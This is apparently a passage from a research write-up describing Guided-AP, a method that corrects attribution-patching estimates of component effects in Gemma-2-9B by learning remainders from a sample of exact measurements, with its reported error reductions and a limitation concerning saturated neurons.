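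On a single prompt, Guided-AP first measures a sample of components with small, medium and large estimates. It adds the median of their remainders to every estimate it has not checked, then uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For example, if five unchecked components have remainders of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, adding the median of 0.2 reduces the total error from 2.8 to 2. The largest error only falls from 2 to 1.8, so exact measurements are still necessary.

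With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error on three tasks by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

The gains are larger when the goal is a component's average effect over many prompts. A component's remainder tends to have the same sign across prompts, so the errors usually don't cancel in the average. Guided-AP learns each component's typical remainder from a few measured prompts and adds it to the average estimate for new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the new prompts. Using the measured effects as the averages was 6 to 15 times worse, presumably because effects vary more from prompt to prompt than remainders do.

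Guided-AP makes no assumption about the cause of a remainder, so it can correct errors that a second derivative would miss. But on a single prompt, it selects components to verify by the size of their estimates, and a saturated component may have an estimate close to zero. Such a component would probably be checked only if it were in the initial sample. A layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, so even if all 256 measurements went into that sample, the chance of checking any particular neuron would be less than 2%.
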